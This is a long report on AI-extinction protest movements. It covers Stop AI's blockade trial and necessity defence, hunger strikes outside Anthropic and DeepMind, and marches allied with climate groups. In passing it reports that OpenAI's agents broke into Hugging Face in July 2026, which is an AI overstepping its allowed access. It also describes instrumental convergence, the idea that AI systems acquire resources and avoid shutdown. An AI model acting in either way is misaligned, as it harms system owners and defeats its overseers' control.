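Begert probably let the jury consider Kaufmyn's necessity defence, though the evidence is second-hand. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a non-profit loosely affiliated with Stop AI, said that the jury had rejected the defence. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) similarly says that the jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. Both accounts imply that the jurors weighed the defence. But a judge can also hear the testimony and then tell the jury to ignore it, as has happened in a climate case, and the defendant's friends might describe that result in much the same way. Begert's written instructions to the jury would show which happened.

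The standard wording in California is public. Under the state's model jury instruction, CALCRIM No. 3403, a defendant who claims necessity has to prove that:

1. she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else
2. she had no adequate legal alternative
3. her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided
4. she actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm
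5. a reasonable person in the circumstances would have believed it too
6. she had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

The defendant has the burden of proof here, which is unusual in a criminal trial, but the standard is lower. She must show that each point is more likely true than not.

Kaufmyn easily met some of these requirements. She did not build AI systems for OpenAI, and nobody seems to have doubted her sincerity. The balance of harms also favoured her, because a cut chain was a minor harm by comparison if the blockade reduced the risk of extinction at all.

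An emergency is harder to show. At a press conference before the trial, Kaufmyn said there was a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years". An ordinary necessity case involves something like breaking into a cabin to escape a blizzard, where waiting even a day could be fatal. The defence's best reply is that the deadline for acting is the last moment when anyone can still prevent the harm, which may come long before the harm itself. Reichstadter made a version of this argument when he said that the companies were pushing people towards a cliff and "no one knows how close that edge is". But not knowing where the edge is gives no reason to act on 22 February in particular, and the group had advertised that afternoon's action in advance, with a registration page.

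Kaufmyn had lawful alternatives. The police had offered the pavement, PauseAI was holding legal protests, and she could have lobbied politicians. She would have had to show that these options were inadequate. She could argue that they were, because activists and researchers had been asking for a pause since 2023 and the companies had carried on. But she weakened that argument after the verdict, when she told Gazetteer SF that Stop AI was turning from the companies towards City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". That suggests lobbying legislators was the obvious thing to try before chaining a door.

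Stop AI had good evidence for only part of what the reasonable-belief requirement demands. A reasonable person could believe that AI might kill everyone. Russell testified to the danger, the group often cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 20 per cent chance, and Kaufmyn liked to quote Altman's description of the worst case as "lights out for all of us". But she also needed a reasonable belief that sitting in front of a closed office was necessary to prevent it, and AI experts can do little to support that belief. The activists could answer that one blockade leads to others and eventually to a ban, but American courts have mostly been unwilling to accept such an indirect link.

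The best-known refusal to allow a necessity defense is *United States v. Schoon*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1991. The defendants had disrupted a tax office in Arizona to protest American policy in El Salvador. The court held that necessity is never available for indirect civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law other than the one or the policy they object to. It reasoned that such protests can't prevent the harm without a further decision by someone else, usually Congress, and that petitioning Congress is always a legal alternative. Stop AI's blockade would count as indirect because the group does not object to trespass law, even though blocking OpenAI's own door is direct action. *Schoon* does not bind California's state courts, but its reasoning fits Stop AI's case closely enough to be a problem for the defense.

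### How climate defendants have fared

American climate cases suggest that getting the necessity defence before a jury is a rare achievement, and that winning with it is rarer.

The closest parallel to Kaufmyn's trial is the trial of the Delta 5, who blocked an oil train in a railway yard in Washington state in 2014. At their trial in January 2016, the judge allowed several days of evidence on necessity, including expert testimony about the climate. He then ruled that the defendants had not shown they lacked legal alternatives, and told the jury not to consider the necessity defence. The jurors convicted all five of trespassing but acquitted them of obstructing a train.

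Ken Ward did better on appeal. In October 2016 he broke into a pipeline facility in the same state and closed a valve that controlled the flow of oil from Canada. The trial judge refused to let him argue necessity. One jury could not agree, and a second convicted him of burglary. In 2019 the state's Court of Appeals overturned the conviction in *State v. Ward* because the judge's refusal had violated his constitutional right to present a defence. Ward's case was stronger than Kaufmyn's because he could show decades of lawful campaigning that he thought had failed, and because closing the valve did stop the oil for a while.

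In 2018, a Boston judge went further and found a group of pipeline protesters not responsible by reason of necessity. But prosecutors had already reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, so the defendants no longer risked jail and never faced a jury.

British courts have let climate defendants say less about their motives and given them far longer sentences. Judges have generally refused to let juries consider a defence of necessity. Some have also forbidden defendants to tell jurors about climate change, and in 2023 a London judge jailed three Insulate Britain activists for seven or eight weeks each for contempt of court after they defied his order. Some juries in criminal damage cases accepted the defence that the owners would have consented to the damage if they had known the facts about the climate. The Court of Appeal largely ended the use of that defence in March 2024, when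 it ruled that the relevant facts concern the damage itself and do not include the reasons for the protest.

In 2022 Parliament also put the old offence of public nuisance into statute, with a maximum of ten years in prison. The Public Order Act 2023 created specific offences of locking oneself to things and interfering with major roads and other infrastructure. In June 2023 ministers also used regulations to widen the legal meaning of "serious disruption", which gave the police more scope to restrict slow marches, but the High Court ruled those regulations unlawful the following year. Index on Censorship reports that Ruby Hamill, a Just Stop Oil supporter, was held in prison for slow-marching at the age of 19.

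The heaviest sentences followed protests on main roads. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal reviewed 16 sentences. It upheld ten and shortened six, including those of Roger Hallam and four others who had planned for activists to climb the gantries over the M25. Two men who had closed the Dartford Crossing for more than a day by climbing its bridge lost their appeal in 2023.

| Defendant | Protest | Original sentence | After appeal |
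|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Hallam | Planning the M25 disruption | 5 years | 4 years |
| Daniel Shaw, Louise Lancaster | Planning the M25 disruption | 4 years each | 3 years each |
| Lucia Whittaker De Abreu, Cressida Gethin | Planning the M25 disruption | 4 years each | 2½ years each |
| Morgan Trowland | Dartford Crossing | 3 years | unchanged |
| Marcus Decker | Dartford Crossing | 2 years 7 months | unchanged |
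| Phoebe Plummer | Soup on the glass over *Sunflowers* | 2 years | unchanged |
| Anna Holland | Soup on the glass over *Sunflowers* | 20 months | unchanged |

The judges in 2025 accepted that a conscientious motive can reduce a protester's blame, but not that it should usually keep people out of prison when the disruption is severe or the defendants have ignored earlier court orders.

The M25 protests delayed huge numbers of drivers, whereas Kaufmyn sat outside an empty office, so the gap between Hallam's four years and Kaufmyn's seven days doesn't show that American courts are lenient with protesters. If Stop AI managed a blockade as large as its theory calls for, the San Francisco bridge prosecution would probably be a better guide than Kaufmyn's case to what would happen next.

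### What the activists gained and lost

The activists wanted a public hearing for their argument, and to some extent they got one when a leading AI researcher explained the danger to a jury under oath. It is much less clear that anyone outside the courtroom noticed, since the press mostly ignored the opening of the trial and about 20 people came to hear Kaufmyn announce her sentence.

Coverage picked up when she went to jail. Outlets in Britain, India and Israel reported it within days, and Democracy Now! was still discussing it in late November. Several outlets quoted or headlined Krueger's suggestion that she might one day be remembered as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". Her jailing drew far more attention than the evidence did, which fits the part of Hallam's theory in which arrest and prison serve as a platform. It also suggests that Stop AI may have put its effort in the wrong place, since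 a guilty plea could have led to jail much sooner. But a plea would have meant giving up Russell's testimony and the onstage subpoena.

The attention did not persuade the jury. Kaufmyn said the verdict "really made me disappointed in humans", and she was surprised that Russell's evidence had not been enough. But the jurors had to decide whether the danger from AI made it necessary to chain that door, and they may have believed all of his evidence and still decided that it did not.

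Very few people bore the consequences. Kaufmyn served a week, owed community service, and could no longer stand on the pavement outside OpenAI, so she could not protest there even lawfully. Reichstadter spent time in jail before trial. OpenAI had to call the police, and its chief executive had to hire lawyers to fight a subpoena, but there is no sign that any of this slowed the company's research.

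### Anthropic's listing day

The blockades continued after the sentencing. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters on Howard Street in San Francisco. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* describes two separate events. The first was a lawful rally for a ban on recursive self-improvement. The speakers included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon said it "literally doesn't matter" whether people invested in the company as long as somebody stopped the research.

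At noon Stop AI took over, and members sat down in front of the entrance. Police arrested four of them at the request of the building's owner. Pho (2026) identifies one as Reichstadter in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, a report for the local news site Mission Local. By half past two, when Pho saw the four in handcuffs, most of the crowd had gone home. Officers then formed a line around the front door, and the remaining protesters walked up and down with their signs. The police gave each of the four a ticket and a court date and let them go.

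This blockade was better targeted than the one in February 2025. It took place on a Thursday, when the company was open and the world's financial press was writing about it. If one of the four goes to trial, the defence will also be able to cite the documents for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company warned that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That would help show that the fear is reasonable, but it would not help much to show that the danger is imminent. The lawful rally outside the same building that morning also makes it harder to claim that there was no legal alternative.

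Organisers told Common Dreams that police also arrested several people at a protest outside the Nasdaq building in Times Square, New York (*‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’*). This was a different campaign with different concerns. One of its organisers, Stop Funding Billionaires, objected that new financial rules would push workers' pension savings into overpriced AI shares. One arrested protester did demand a freeze on "reckless AI development", and also asked the government not to bail out the technology companies when the bubble bursts.

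In San Francisco, Krueger doubted that the day's protests would much influence the people inside the building. He said some of Anthropic's staff had "really drunk the Kool-Aid".

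## What did the hunger strikes outside AI companies demand and achieve?

Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 1 September 2025, while still awaiting trial for the OpenAI blockades. Within a week, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet followed him with hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. In November 2026, Elliot Callender began another at Anthropic. Neither company appears to have granted any of the strikers' demands, but the strikes got more press than protests by one or two people usually do, and the first led directly to others.

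### How a fast puts pressure on a company

Nearly all the harm of a hunger strike falls on the striker, whereas a blockade disrupts the people it targets, since staff can't get in and somebody has to call the police. The hunger striker names a decision-maker, asks for something that person could grant, and stays in view while getting weaker. The decision-maker must either grant the demand or ignore a suffering person in public. Onlookers learn at least that the striker is sincere, because few people would go without food for weeks over a belief they held lightly.

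Fasting on a pavement obstructs nothing and usually breaks no law, so it is neither direct action nor civil disobedience. It suits a tiny movement because one person can do it, the police have little reason to intervene, and it can last for weeks. By contrast, police ended Stop AI's February 2025 blockade the same day.

A hunger strike is weaker outside a prison than inside one. The state has custody of prisoners and a duty to keep them alive, so it eventually has to concede, force-feed them or let them die. A company has no such duty to a protester outside its office and can wait. Gandhi regarded the prison fasts of suffragettes and Irish republicans as coercive, close to blackmail, whereas he meant his own fasts as appeals to the conscience of fellow Indians.

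The AI strikers also appealed to conscience by choosing targets who had already acknowledged the danger. The chief executives of Anthropic and DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, had both signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sheremet made this point in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* (Waite, 2025): "if you say something like that, your actions match".

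### San Francisco, September 2025

Reichstadter brought a folding chair and a chalkboard that read "Hunger Strike Day 1". The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reports that he ate chicken and pasta on 31 August and then took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. One of his posts on X, dated 7 September, calls that day the fifth, which would mean he started on the 3rd, when he announced the strike online. The other evidence suggests he started on the 1st. He stopped after 30 days, around the end of September.

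His statement, which readers discussed on the forum LessWrong under the title *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions", repair the harm already done, do everything they could to end the race to more powerful AI, and tell the public how dangerous it was. He gave The San Francisco Standard a shorter list:

- Anthropic should stop endangering lives by developing AI
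- it should use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations
- Amodei should explain why he believes he has the right to risk other people's lives

Reichstadter would have ended his fast for much less than this. On the first day he left a letter for Amodei with a security guard, asking for a meeting, and he told the Standard that he would continue until Amodei agreed to one. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) describes him as waiting for an answer. Anthropic could easily have given him a meeting or an answer, although agreeing could have encouraged another hunger striker.

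One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that Anthropic's reputation for being more careful than its rivals made it the better target. Many of its employees care about safety, so a starving man at the entrance would start arguments inside the building, and Amodei had warned about AI so often that having security remove him would look inconsistent. OpenAI would probably have removed him sooner, given its history with Stop AI. Reichstadter seems to have had the employees in mind too. On a video call, he told Sheremet the biblical story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people there, and said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

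### London and the conditional promise

Trazzi, a 29-year-old who had worked in AI safety research, began on 5 September. Sheremet, who had dropped out of a master's degree in AI, travelled from Amsterdam and joined him on the third day. On 11 September Trazzi announced that he had fainted and was stopping on the advice of two doctors, but Sheremet carried on. Trazzi fasted for about seven days, although the London strike is usually said to have lasted 16.

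Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter did. In an open letter, he asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. He complained to Waite that many people had misread this as a demand that DeepMind stop immediately.

Suppose four companies are racing, and all of them would prefer that nobody build superintelligence yet. If one stops alone, it loses customers and staff but barely reduces the danger, so each keeps going. A company loses nothing by promising to stop if the others do, as long as any rival refuses to make the same promise. Once all four have promised, all four have to stop. Trazzi told reporters that if enough leaders made this promise publicly, "you get global coordination around a pause". He had looked for a demand that would help and that Hassabis might agree to within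 a couple of weeks.

The promise is weak because it may never take effect. A single refusal releases everyone, so even a company that doesn't want to stop could readily make it. Critics in the AI safety movement thought the companies would never all agree unless governments forced them to, and that Trazzi should have asked Hassabis to call for government action. Defenders answered that asking for so little was the appeal, because DeepMind had little reason to refuse and its agreement would have been excellent publicity for the idea of a pause.

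The wording of the demands also varied. Thubron quotes Trazzi asking Hassabis to say that DeepMind "would not release any more frontier models" if the other labs stopped too. Halting releases is much weaker than halting development, because a company could keep training stronger models and use them privately. It could also use them to design their successors, which is what many of these activists fear most.

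### What the companies did

Neither company responded publicly, according to UnHerd. Trazzi posted that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on the letter, but no reply followed.

Some employees were more forthcoming. Waite reports that several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices stopped to talk, though many more walked past with their eyes on the floor. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, a post introducing his documentary about the protest, Trazzi says the strike "received internal support from employees at DeepMind". He doesn't say in the post how many employees supported it or what they did. If those employees were already worried about AI, their support doesn't show that the strike changed anyone's mind.

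The strikers did better with the press, getting coverage from Business Insider, The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News. This counts against the prediction of a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, who expected the fast to reach almost nobody outside circles that already agreed with it. But it is unknown how many people read the stories or whether any of them came to share the strikers' fears.

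Neither Trazzi nor Reichstadter claimed victory when he ended his hunger strike. Trazzi wrote that his strike was over "but the movement continues". Reichstadter was angrier, condemning a "malignant conspiracy" that he said flourished under the protection of corrupt and inept governments. Six months later, Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reported that Reichstadter's strike had failed to pause the development of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

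Trazzi's demand may have come closer to success. In a January 2026 interview, a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause, and he answered, "I think so." Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) takes this from the website of the campaign Trazzi now runs, which has an interest in making the remark sound important. Hassabis made it four months after the strike, and there is no evidence that the strike prompted it. Trazzi was still leading marches for the same promise in July, so he evidently did not consider the matter settled.

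### Elliot Callender's eight conditions

Callender, 22, began posting daily updates from outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the company's shares started trading. His demand, narrower than Reichstadter's, is that Anthropic "stop doing RSI", or recursive self-improvement. Davis (2026) notes in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that the company had recently told regulators its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against RSI.

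Callender published eight conditions and said that any one of them would end the strike. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) gives them as follows:

1. Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all of its products.
2. Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a bilateral treaty.
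3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI within the country.
5. Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as ways to improve human cognition.
6. Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
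8. His health deteriorates past limits he has set.

The warning is the only one of these demands that Anthropic could plausibly grant. In it, Anthropic would have to explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources or avoid being shut down. It would also have to say how long researchers have been discussing extinction and mention the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic had already told prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose existential risks, so Callender was partly asking it to tell its customers the same thing. Still, few companies would voluntarily put that heading on a product or add a paragraph about a competitor's accident.

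The last four conditions are unusual for a hunger strike because Anthropic has no control over them. They give Callender honourable ways to stop, which is sensible for his health, but they also show Anthropic that the strike will end even if it does nothing. His stated plan relies on embarrassing the company. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes him saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to continue for more than 40 days. If Anthropic added the warning, he intended to take the same demand to OpenAI. He also asked Californians to phone Governor Gavin Newsom's office to request a special legislative session on RSI.

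A second protester, Sky Parker, joined on the second day, planning to fast for four days. On Thanksgiving several supporters sat with Callender around a table set with empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately reply when Davis asked for comment. On 2 December Callender was on the tenth day of his hunger strike, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

On 30 November, the eighth day of Callender's strike, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he gave better security and alignment as the reasons. Supporters of the strike might be tempted to credit it for the announcement. Amodei also called fully automated RSI "dangerous and ill-advised" and asked Congress for a waiting period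 of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one.

The fast is unlikely to have caused any of this. Anthropic presumably decided to miss a November start before Callender had been fasting for very long, and Amodei was continuing an argument he had begun in a September essay. thezvi, in *AI #197*, summarises the new essay as a plan for legislation and the steps Anthropic had taken by itself. The delay also met none of Callender's conditions. He and Amodei agree that AI building its own successors is dangerous, but Amodei wants to slow the process and keep people involved, while Callender wants it to stop.

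### Climate hunger strikes

In 2022, Reichstadter fasted for 14 days in Miami to demand that the county's mayor declare a climate emergency. Other climate activists had fasted outside the offices of national leaders, with mixed results.

The most successful of these fasts took place in Berlin in 2021. On 30 August a group of young activists set up camp in the government quarter and demanded a public conversation with the three main candidates for chancellor before the election on 26 September, as well as a citizens' assembly on climate policy. Most gave up before the end. The last two, Henning Jeschke and Lea Bonasera, also stopped drinking the day before the vote, and within hours Olaf Scholz agreed to meet them publicly after the election. He did so that November, shortly before becoming chancellor. The conversation led to no policy change that satisfied them, and they helped found Last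 Generation, which began blocking German roads in January 2022. Reichstadter used the tactics in the opposite order, starting with blockades and later fasting.

Five members of the Sunrise Movement, an American youth climate group, began a hunger strike outside the White House on 20 October 2021. They wanted President Biden to keep his climate promises in a huge spending bill before Congress. They stopped after two weeks without getting what they wanted. Biden already supported most of their demands, but Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator whose vote the party needed, opposed the bill's main clean electricity programme. Congress did pass a major climate law the following August, after long negotiations with Manchin, but there is little reason to credit the hunger strike.

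In March 2024 Wolfgang Metzeler-Kick, an engineer, began another hunger strike in Berlin, and others joined him. They asked Scholz, now chancellor, to state officially that the climate crisis endangered the survival of human civilisation and that there was already too much carbon dioxide in the air. The statement would have cost no public money, but Scholz refused to let the strikers dictate what he said. The strike ended in June, after about three months, and Scholz had not made the statement.

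The 2021 hunger strikers won a conversation with a politician who faced an election the next day. Reichstadter made a similarly modest request for a meeting with Amodei, but Amodei had no voters to worry about. The White House fast had a different problem, which was that Biden could not meet its demand without Manchin's vote. The AI strikes also face this problem, because Amodei cannot stop the race at other companies. Trazzi avoided it by asking Hassabis for a conditional promise, which Hassabis could have made quickly and on his own.

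Three cases are too few to show when hunger strikes work, and existing research helps little. Much of it concerns prisoners, whose jailers are responsible for keeping them alive. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post had reviewed the evidence on large nonviolent protests and was about 90 per cent confident that such protests work, but thought hunger strikes were too different for that evidence to apply. The commenter was undecided about whether hunger strikes help, and thought people in effective altruism were too quick to conclude that they don't.

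### Is it fair to fast at someone?

One objection to hunger strikes is that they are a way to get a decision without winning the argument. A strike shows that the striker is frightened, but not that the fear is justified. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is science fiction learns nothing about AI from watching a man starve, and may reasonably resent the pressure. If Anthropic gave in, it would also have trouble justifying a refusal to the next person, who might be fasting for faster AI development because a relative has an incurable disease.

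The strikers answer the charge of bullying unbelievers by saying that their targets already accept that AI is dangerous. Reichstadter said that Anthropic was building technology that "their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk". This is a good answer to the charge, but it isn't enough to make the strikers' case, because Amodei can believe both that AI might kill everyone and that the world is safer if Anthropic stays at the frontier than if it leaves. The strikers think he is wrong about the second point, and fasting doesn't address that disagreement.

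Another objection is that a company can ignore a striker who isn't willing to die, because the strike will end anyway. A striker who is willing to die may still lose, and the movement would then lose a committed activist. Sheremet said from the start that he would stay for one to three weeks. Trazzi answered that the fast could succeed by bringing in other people, as it did when Sheremet arrived.

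Critics worry most that the hunger strikes will draw in other people. The sceptical commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post argued that attention for one striker would encourage others to harm themselves to get it too, and reported the post to the forum's moderators. Some people who expect the world to end soon may already be in despair, and so badly placed to judge whether a fast is worth the risk. The age of potential strikers is also a concern. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had become concerned about AI only about three months earlier, sat with Reichstadter one Friday and told The San Francisco Standard that she might begin a hunger strike of her own.

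The strikers took precautions. Reichstadter coached Sheremet on vitamins and electrolytes, Callender set his health limits in advance, and Trazzi stopped when doctors told him to. Their defenders add that adults may take risks with their own bodies that they could not impose on others. Trazzi told critics during the strike that he was watching his health and thought a fast of that length was relatively safe, but he fainted within days. He said "That's the goal" when Waite asked whether even more people might risk their bodies or freedom.

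## How large has the wider protest movement become, and have climate groups joined it?

Most people who protest against AI go on lawful marches rather than blocking doors or fasting. These marches grew from a few dozen people in 2025 to a few hundred in 2026. Climate activists helped to organise several of the larger events, and some climate organisations now run their own campaigns against AI companies, though mostly over issues other than the risk of human extinction.

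### The marches

| Date | Place | Organiser | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | A few dozen, perhaps 75 | DeepMind should keep its safety-testing commitments |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 | AI chief executives should back a pause; binding citizens' assemblies |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 | Each lab should promise to pause if the others do |
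| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and allies | 200 to 400 | The same promise |
| 20 October 2026 | About 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | About two dozen in San Francisco; national total unknown | Freeze AI until the public has a say |
| 14 November 2026 | About 20 cities | Stop the AI Race | About 150 in San Francisco, 100 in Paris | A US-China treaty banning superintelligence |
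| Late November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds | Pause advanced AI and regulate it more tightly |

At the 2025 protest at DeepMind, PauseAI accused Google of breaking voluntary commitments it had signed on testing its most powerful models. According to *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), DeepMind did not let the UK's AI Security Institute examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. PauseAI UK followed the protest with an open letter signed by more than 60 British politicians, and a couple of months later Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google might have done this anyway, but it is one of the few cases in which a company did something AI protesters had asked for.

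The turnout figures are rough, so a difference of a hundred people between two marches may only reflect who was counting. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the February march at 300 people at its peak, while Pull the Plug estimated 500 over the whole day. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* says a couple of hundred. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) claims "thousands", which none of the other counts supports. For July, Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* takes its figure from the San Francisco Chronicle, while rf-news' *San Francisco* gives about 350 and Financial Express about 400.

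Miller says attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled roughly every seven months. A commenter on his post doubted this because turnout had barely changed between November 2023 and May 2024, and about half of the February crowd had come with Pull the Plug. The commenter estimated that four protests over two and a half years had drawn about 20, 20, 40 and 150 of PauseAI's own supporters. Miller largely agreed and said nobody should treat seven months as an exact figure, though he thought 150 was too low because many people had come for both groups. He also said turnout depends heavily on how much work the organisers put in, so a bigger march may reflect better organising more than wider concern.

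PauseAI UK hopes eventually to bring a million people to Westminster. If turnout started at 300 and doubled every seven months, it would take almost seven years to reach a million, so Miller's scenario relies on an AI disaster, short of extinction, to bring people out suddenly.

Some evidence suggests that alarming news brings people in. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic made the news. But signing up is much easier than marching, and two months later La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* counted about 150 people at the San Francisco rally, fewer than in July. Stop the AI Race held rallies in about 20 cities that day, so its total turnout may still have grown.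 Yeni Şafak reports only that hundreds marched in London later that month, so the crowd could have been much bigger than February's or the same size.

Extinction Rebellion grew far faster than the AI protest movement has. It started with about 1,000 people, and within six months police were arresting more of its supporters in a fortnight than have joined any AI march. PauseAI was nearly three years old when 300 people marched through King's Cross. The comparison is a little unfair, since environmental groups had campaigned on the climate for decades before Extinction Rebellion started recruiting, while few people had thought about AI risk before ChatGPT.

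The October protests borrowed their slogan from the nuclear freeze campaign. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, looks for lessons in that larger movement, which brought roughly a million people to New York in June 1982. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters. If every site had drawn that many, the national total would have been around 1,200, but some campuses may have drawn far more.

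### Which climate activists joined?

Pull the Plug has the closest link to Extinction Rebellion. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set it up at the end of 2025 with Frieda Lurken, whom Transformer describes as a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. The group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI is developed, a demand adapted from one of Extinction Rebellion's original demands. It has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry.

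Pull the Plug also disrupts events, on a small scale. In the autumn of 2026, four of its activists, one of them a former climate protester, went to a London hotel where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was addressing a dinner. Two unfurled a banner and shouted until people wrestled them out of the door, while another filmed. A member who had climbed onto a chair at an AI conference the previous month drew more attention. Formosa Deportiva reports that her outburst got 153,000 likes on Instagram, or about 500 for every member of the group, though liking a post doesn't commit anyone to taking part.

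The February march ended in a Bloomsbury church hall, where a group called Assemble ran a people's assembly. ZNetwork's *Inside the fight for radical democracy in Britain's new left party* reports that Roger Hallam and a few Just Stop Oil activists set up Assemble in March 2024, with seed money from the Climate Emergency Fund. By then, many Just Stop Oil supporters were stuck on bail for years, and recruits were hard to find. Sarah Lunnon, a co-founder of Just Stop Oil, told fellow activists that the present system of government could not deal with the climate crisis and would have to change first. Assemble has no policies of its own, and on Lunnon's view AI is one more subject for an assembly.

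Extinction Rebellion itself had a smaller presence at the march. One of its media volunteers joined and wrote afterwards that the march's message was close to the group's own three demands. When a passer-by asked what she feared most about AI, she began with the energy and water that data centres use, because her darker fears were harder to explain to a stranger. Those fears were about warfare and surveillance, and she did not mention extinction.

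In the United States, a climate organisation joined under its own name. The Sunrise Movement became famous in 2018 when its members occupied Nancy Pelosi's office in Congress to demand a Green New Deal, a programme of public spending on clean energy and jobs. On 10 August 2026 it used the same tactic against OpenAI. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Sunrise, the anti-AI group QuitGPT and the Young Democratic Socialists of America held a training on campus organising. More than 30 students then gathered at OpenAI's new lobbying office near the White House and occupied the lobby to protest against the AI industry's political spending, some with signs reading "OpenAI Bought My Senator". The occupation ended with 13 arrests for unlawful entry, according to a police report obtained by Wilkins.

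Climate activists seem to have come to AI partly because their own cause had stalled. Weigel (2026) reports in *The Green New Deal fades as climate activism evolves* that Sunrise barely talks about the Green New Deal any more and has turned to opposing Donald Trump's authoritarianism. The Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate and labour groups, closed at the end of 2025. Its campaigns director, Saul Levin, moved on to fighting data centres, according to Rim Country Gazette's *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe* (2026).

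Veterans of Sunrise and the climate group 350.org also helped launch Irreplaceable, which organised the October protests. Irreplaceable lists Sunrise, Climate Defenders and Food & Water Watch among the partners for its *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, alongside Stop the AI Race and a nurses' union.

Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* calls the campaign "ostensibly grassroots". It reports that Irreplaceable pays organisers $2,000 a week and discloses no donors, and that one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. The undisclosed donors are a better ground for complaint than the pay, since unions and environmental charities also pay organisers. Someone who comes to a rally about electricity bills might reasonably want to know whether people who mainly fear extinction are funding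 it.

### How do their demands differ?

At the Washington occupation, student organiser Raya Gupta talked about jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections bought by technology companies. In King's Cross, picture-book illustrators complained that AI companies were taking their work. These harms are already happening or easy to imagine, and preventing them would take different laws than preventing extinction.

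A data centre that ran on wind power, recycled its water and employed union electricians would answer many of the environmental and labour complaints, but its owner could still use it to train a superintelligence. The pause that Stop the AI Race wants would halt the training of more powerful models but leave existing ones in use, so illustrators could keep losing work to them.

Local opposition to data centres is a separate movement and has probably drawn in more people. Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, counted at least 37 related arrests in the United States between January and early August 2026. That is more than twice as many as in the February 2025 blockade of OpenAI and the Washington occupation combined. Not all of them resulted from planned civil disobedience. In Hobart, Indiana, police arrested a maintenance manager, Pablo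 Payan, at a public meeting about an Amazon data centre after he declined to identify himself before speaking. Climate groups have readily joined the opposition, and local Sunrise groups have campaigned against data centres in Dallas, Denver, Pittsburgh and Lansing. In June more than 500 organisations, most of them environmental or related, asked Congress for a national moratorium on building the largest data centres. This demand comes closest to serving both climate groups and people who want to pause AI, because frontier models need enormous data centres, but companies could still train models in existing data centres or build new ones abroad.

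Climate activists and AI safety groups both gain from working together. Climate activists get a growing cause with bipartisan support, and a way to oppose new gas power. Rim Country Gazette cites an estimate from a US government laboratory that data centres could account for about a third of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. The safety groups get more people, experienced organisers and allies with their own members. PauseAI's *AI not just coming for your job* sets out a campaign to win over unions, student groups, parents and healthcare workers. Miller calls fears about jobs and autonomous weapons "a good stepping stone" towards the fear of extinction.

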